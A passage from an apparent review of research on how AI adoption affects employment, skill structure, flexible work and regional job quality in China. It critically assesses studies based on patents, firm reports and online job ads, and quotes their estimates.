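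Patents show where people invent AI, which may be far from where firms use it. The study's treatment of provinces with no patents is a bigger problem. The lowest value in the data corresponds to 0.0001 patents, evidently a stand-in for zero. On the study's logarithmic scale, going from that value to one patent is as large a step as going from one patent to 10,000. Taken literally, the main estimate implies that a province's first AI patent goes with a 23% fall in employment. The result is therefore weak evidence for a national net loss of jobs.

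Sun and Lin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Focus, Labor Skill Structure, and Employment Demand*, used more recent data but examined only job creation. They matched listed companies' annual reports from 2007 to 2023 with online job ads and found that companies that focused more on AI advertised more AI jobs, and more kinds of them. This is close to what one would expect of any company that adopts AI, and it leaves out other jobs that these companies may have stopped advertising. The more useful finding is that these companies relied more on outside hiring than on training their own staff. This complicates Lai's proposal that firms provide part of the training workers need, and gives the government a reason to support that training, as he recommends.

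Official lists of new occupations are even weaker evidence. Zhao Yiliang (2026), in the newspaper commentary *科技变革孕育就业新岗位*, counts 121 new occupations in eight batches since 2019. The latest batch has 11, including technicians who work with physical robots controlled by AI. A listed occupation may have a hundred workers or a million, and some of them may have done the same work before under another title. Zhao notes that some new occupations still lack national standards and that training lags behind.

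He also reports that surveyed urban unemployment averaged 5.2% from January to August 2026, the same as a year earlier, so there was no sudden national collapse in employment. The rate doesn't separate AI's effect from that of other factors.

### Is the result polarization or skill upgrading?

Peng found mild polarization inside listed companies. He classed staff with a bachelor's degree or more as high-skilled, those with a junior-college diploma as middle-skilled and those with high school or less as low-skilled. An increase from no mentions of AI to one was associated with about 6% more high-skilled staff and 4% more low-skilled staff, but no clear change in the number of middle-skilled staff. The middle group's share of staff fell by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Education is also an imperfect guide to pay, which economists usually use to define polarization.

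Results from recruitment data differ. In *Artificial Intelligence, Human Capital Structure and Flexible Work*, Liu Xing, Zhang Haotian and Tian Xuan (2025) analyzed more than 200 million online job ads from 2014 to 2024. They scored each occupation's exposure to AI by how much its tasks overlapped with those in AI patents, then averaged the scores across the jobs each firm advertised. They used a list of 120 terms to identify flexible jobs, including internships, part-time work, agency work and outsourcing.

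When a firm's exposure rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, the flexible share of its job ads rose by 1.130 percentage points. This is an increase of about a third, since the average share was 3.2%. The authors argue that AI simplifies tasks, which lets firms replace some full-time staff with cheaper flexible workers who use AI. Consistent with this, ads for flexible jobs in more exposed occupations listed slightly fewer required skills.

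Their estimates of the number of job ads per firm show which workers are in demand. Each figure below is the change associated with the same rise in exposure.

| Requirement or pay in the ad | Full-time ads | Flexible ads |
|---|---:|---:|
| Up to 8,000 yuan a month | −15.2 | +1.2 |
| Above 8,000 yuan a month | +34.5 | +0.6 |
| Less than a bachelor's degree | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | +19.5 | +0.8 |
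| Less than three years' experience | −3.6 | +0.1 |
| Three years' experience or more | +22.9 | +1.7 |

Full-time demand moved towards better-paid, better-educated and more experienced people, which looks like skill upgrading. Flexible demand rose at every level. Whether workers are divided by pay, education or experience, full-time ads increased by about 19 in total and flexible ads by fewer than two, so most of the additional ads were for full-time jobs. For lower-paid and less experienced workers, full-time ads fell by far more than flexible ads rose. For people without a bachelor's degree, full-time ads barely fell and flexible ads rose by more. In all three divisions, demand for the less skilled group moved from full-time towards flexible jobs, so AI may strengthen the kind of segmentation between secure and insecure jobs that Lai studied early in his career.

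These figures cannot rule out polarization, because Liu and colleagues split workers into two groups and detecting a shrinking middle takes at least three. The exposure measure is a larger problem. A firm that stops advertising for warehouse staff and starts advertising for analysts becomes more "exposed" even if it uses no AI, and the pay and education in its ads rise too. Liu and colleagues also predicted exposure from outside factors, such as AI exposure in the same industries in the United States, and again found that it raised demand for flexible workers, but that test does not cover the figures on pay, education and experience. Their list of terms also includes words such as "online" and "flexible", which can appear in ads for ordinary full-time jobs. The data also come from job ads, so they don't show whom firms actually hired.

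The provincial data also suggest skill upgrading. Santhadkitjakarn and Watanapongvanich found fewer low- and medium-skilled workers where AI patents grew, but no significant change in the number of high-skilled workers. When they allowed for delayed effects, the high-skilled share rose. A workforce can become more skilled on average without any new skilled jobs if less-skilled workers lose their jobs.

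Pay data from Pan and colleagues give another reason to doubt polarization in China. In their survey, routine work is at the bottom of the pay scale, not in the middle. Work that uses social skills pays about 1.2 times as much an hour, and cognitive work pays 1.3 to 1.7 times as much. A shift from routine work to work that uses social skills would therefore move people from the bottom towards the middle. If AI also reduced cognitive work, the best-paid group would shrink too, which fits neither polarization nor skill upgrading.

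Better-matched applicants do not necessarily find work more easily. In Zhang and Li's recruitment data, 40% to 45% of applications involved a mismatch, where the applicant was overqualified or had studied the wrong subject. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, mismatch became less common in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as data analysis and content creation. Zhang and Li think clearer job ads and higher requirements discouraged unsuitable applicants. But applications for these jobs rose, and employers replied to a smaller share of them. China also lifted most of its pandemic restrictions within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so the reopening may explain some of the change.

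These findings support Lai's view that mismatch is widespread, but they complicate his remedy, because overqualified applicants may already have the skills for better jobs but be unable to find them. Lai's diagnosis fits the skilled trades better. Zhao reports more than 1.5 openings for every jobseeker with those skills, in a year when 12.7 million students were due to graduate.

### How do effects differ by region and sector?

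AI appears to improve job quality most in the east. Zhang Hongyu, Li Xiang and Ding Tao (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment Quality*, combined data on 30 provinces from 2011 to 2022 into an index of employment quality, which Lai also measured by region in 2011. They compared this index with AI patent applications, allowing for lasting differences between places and for national trends. They estimate that 1% more applications raised the index by 0.069% in the east, 0.063% in the center and 0.052% in the west. The difference is modest, since doubling applications would raise the index by about 5% in the east and 4% in the west.

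The authors attribute the gap to the east's stronger technology and service industries, and to western provinces' reliance on natural resources and labor-intensive work. Patents are as weak a measure of AI use here as in the study of total employment. An index of job quality also does not measure the number of jobs, and it can rise because the worst jobs disappear. Average quality could therefore improve while employment falls, but Santhadkitjakarn and Watanapongvanich give no separate estimates of job losses for the three regions.

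Other studies suggest that AI's benefits and risks fall in different places. Sun and Lin found that attention to AI created more AI vacancies in regions where AI was already well developed. Liu and colleagues found that exposure to AI raised the share of job ads for flexible work more in provinces with higher registered unemployment, where workers have less bargaining power. Without intervention, AI jobs may therefore concentrate in leading regions while weaker labor markets get more insecure work. The State Council's plan to steer data labeling and device manufacturing inland addresses the concentration of jobs, but it could add to insecure work in weaker labor markets if the jobs it brings are insecure.

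Labor-intensive firms did better than others in both studies of listed companies. Peng found a positive effect that was about twice as large in labor-intensive industries, and the negative effect Yin found was less than half as large in labor-intensive firms as in capital-intensive ones. Yin suggests that machines replace people more easily where production already depends on equipment. The October 2026 opinion calls for particular caution in labor-intensive industries. These older data don't show that such firms were the most vulnerable, though a small percentage loss there can still affect many people.

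Service jobs may be less secure than the sector's growth suggests. In the main simulation by Pan and colleagues, the share of employment in routine jobs falls by 40.7% from its starting level. Changes within services account for 22.4 points of that fall, the movement of workers out of manufacturing for 10.3, and changes within manufacturing for 8.0. In its plan for 2026 to 2030, the government counts on services to absorb more workers. On these figures, a factory worker who moves into a routine service job would soon face a decline in routine work again.
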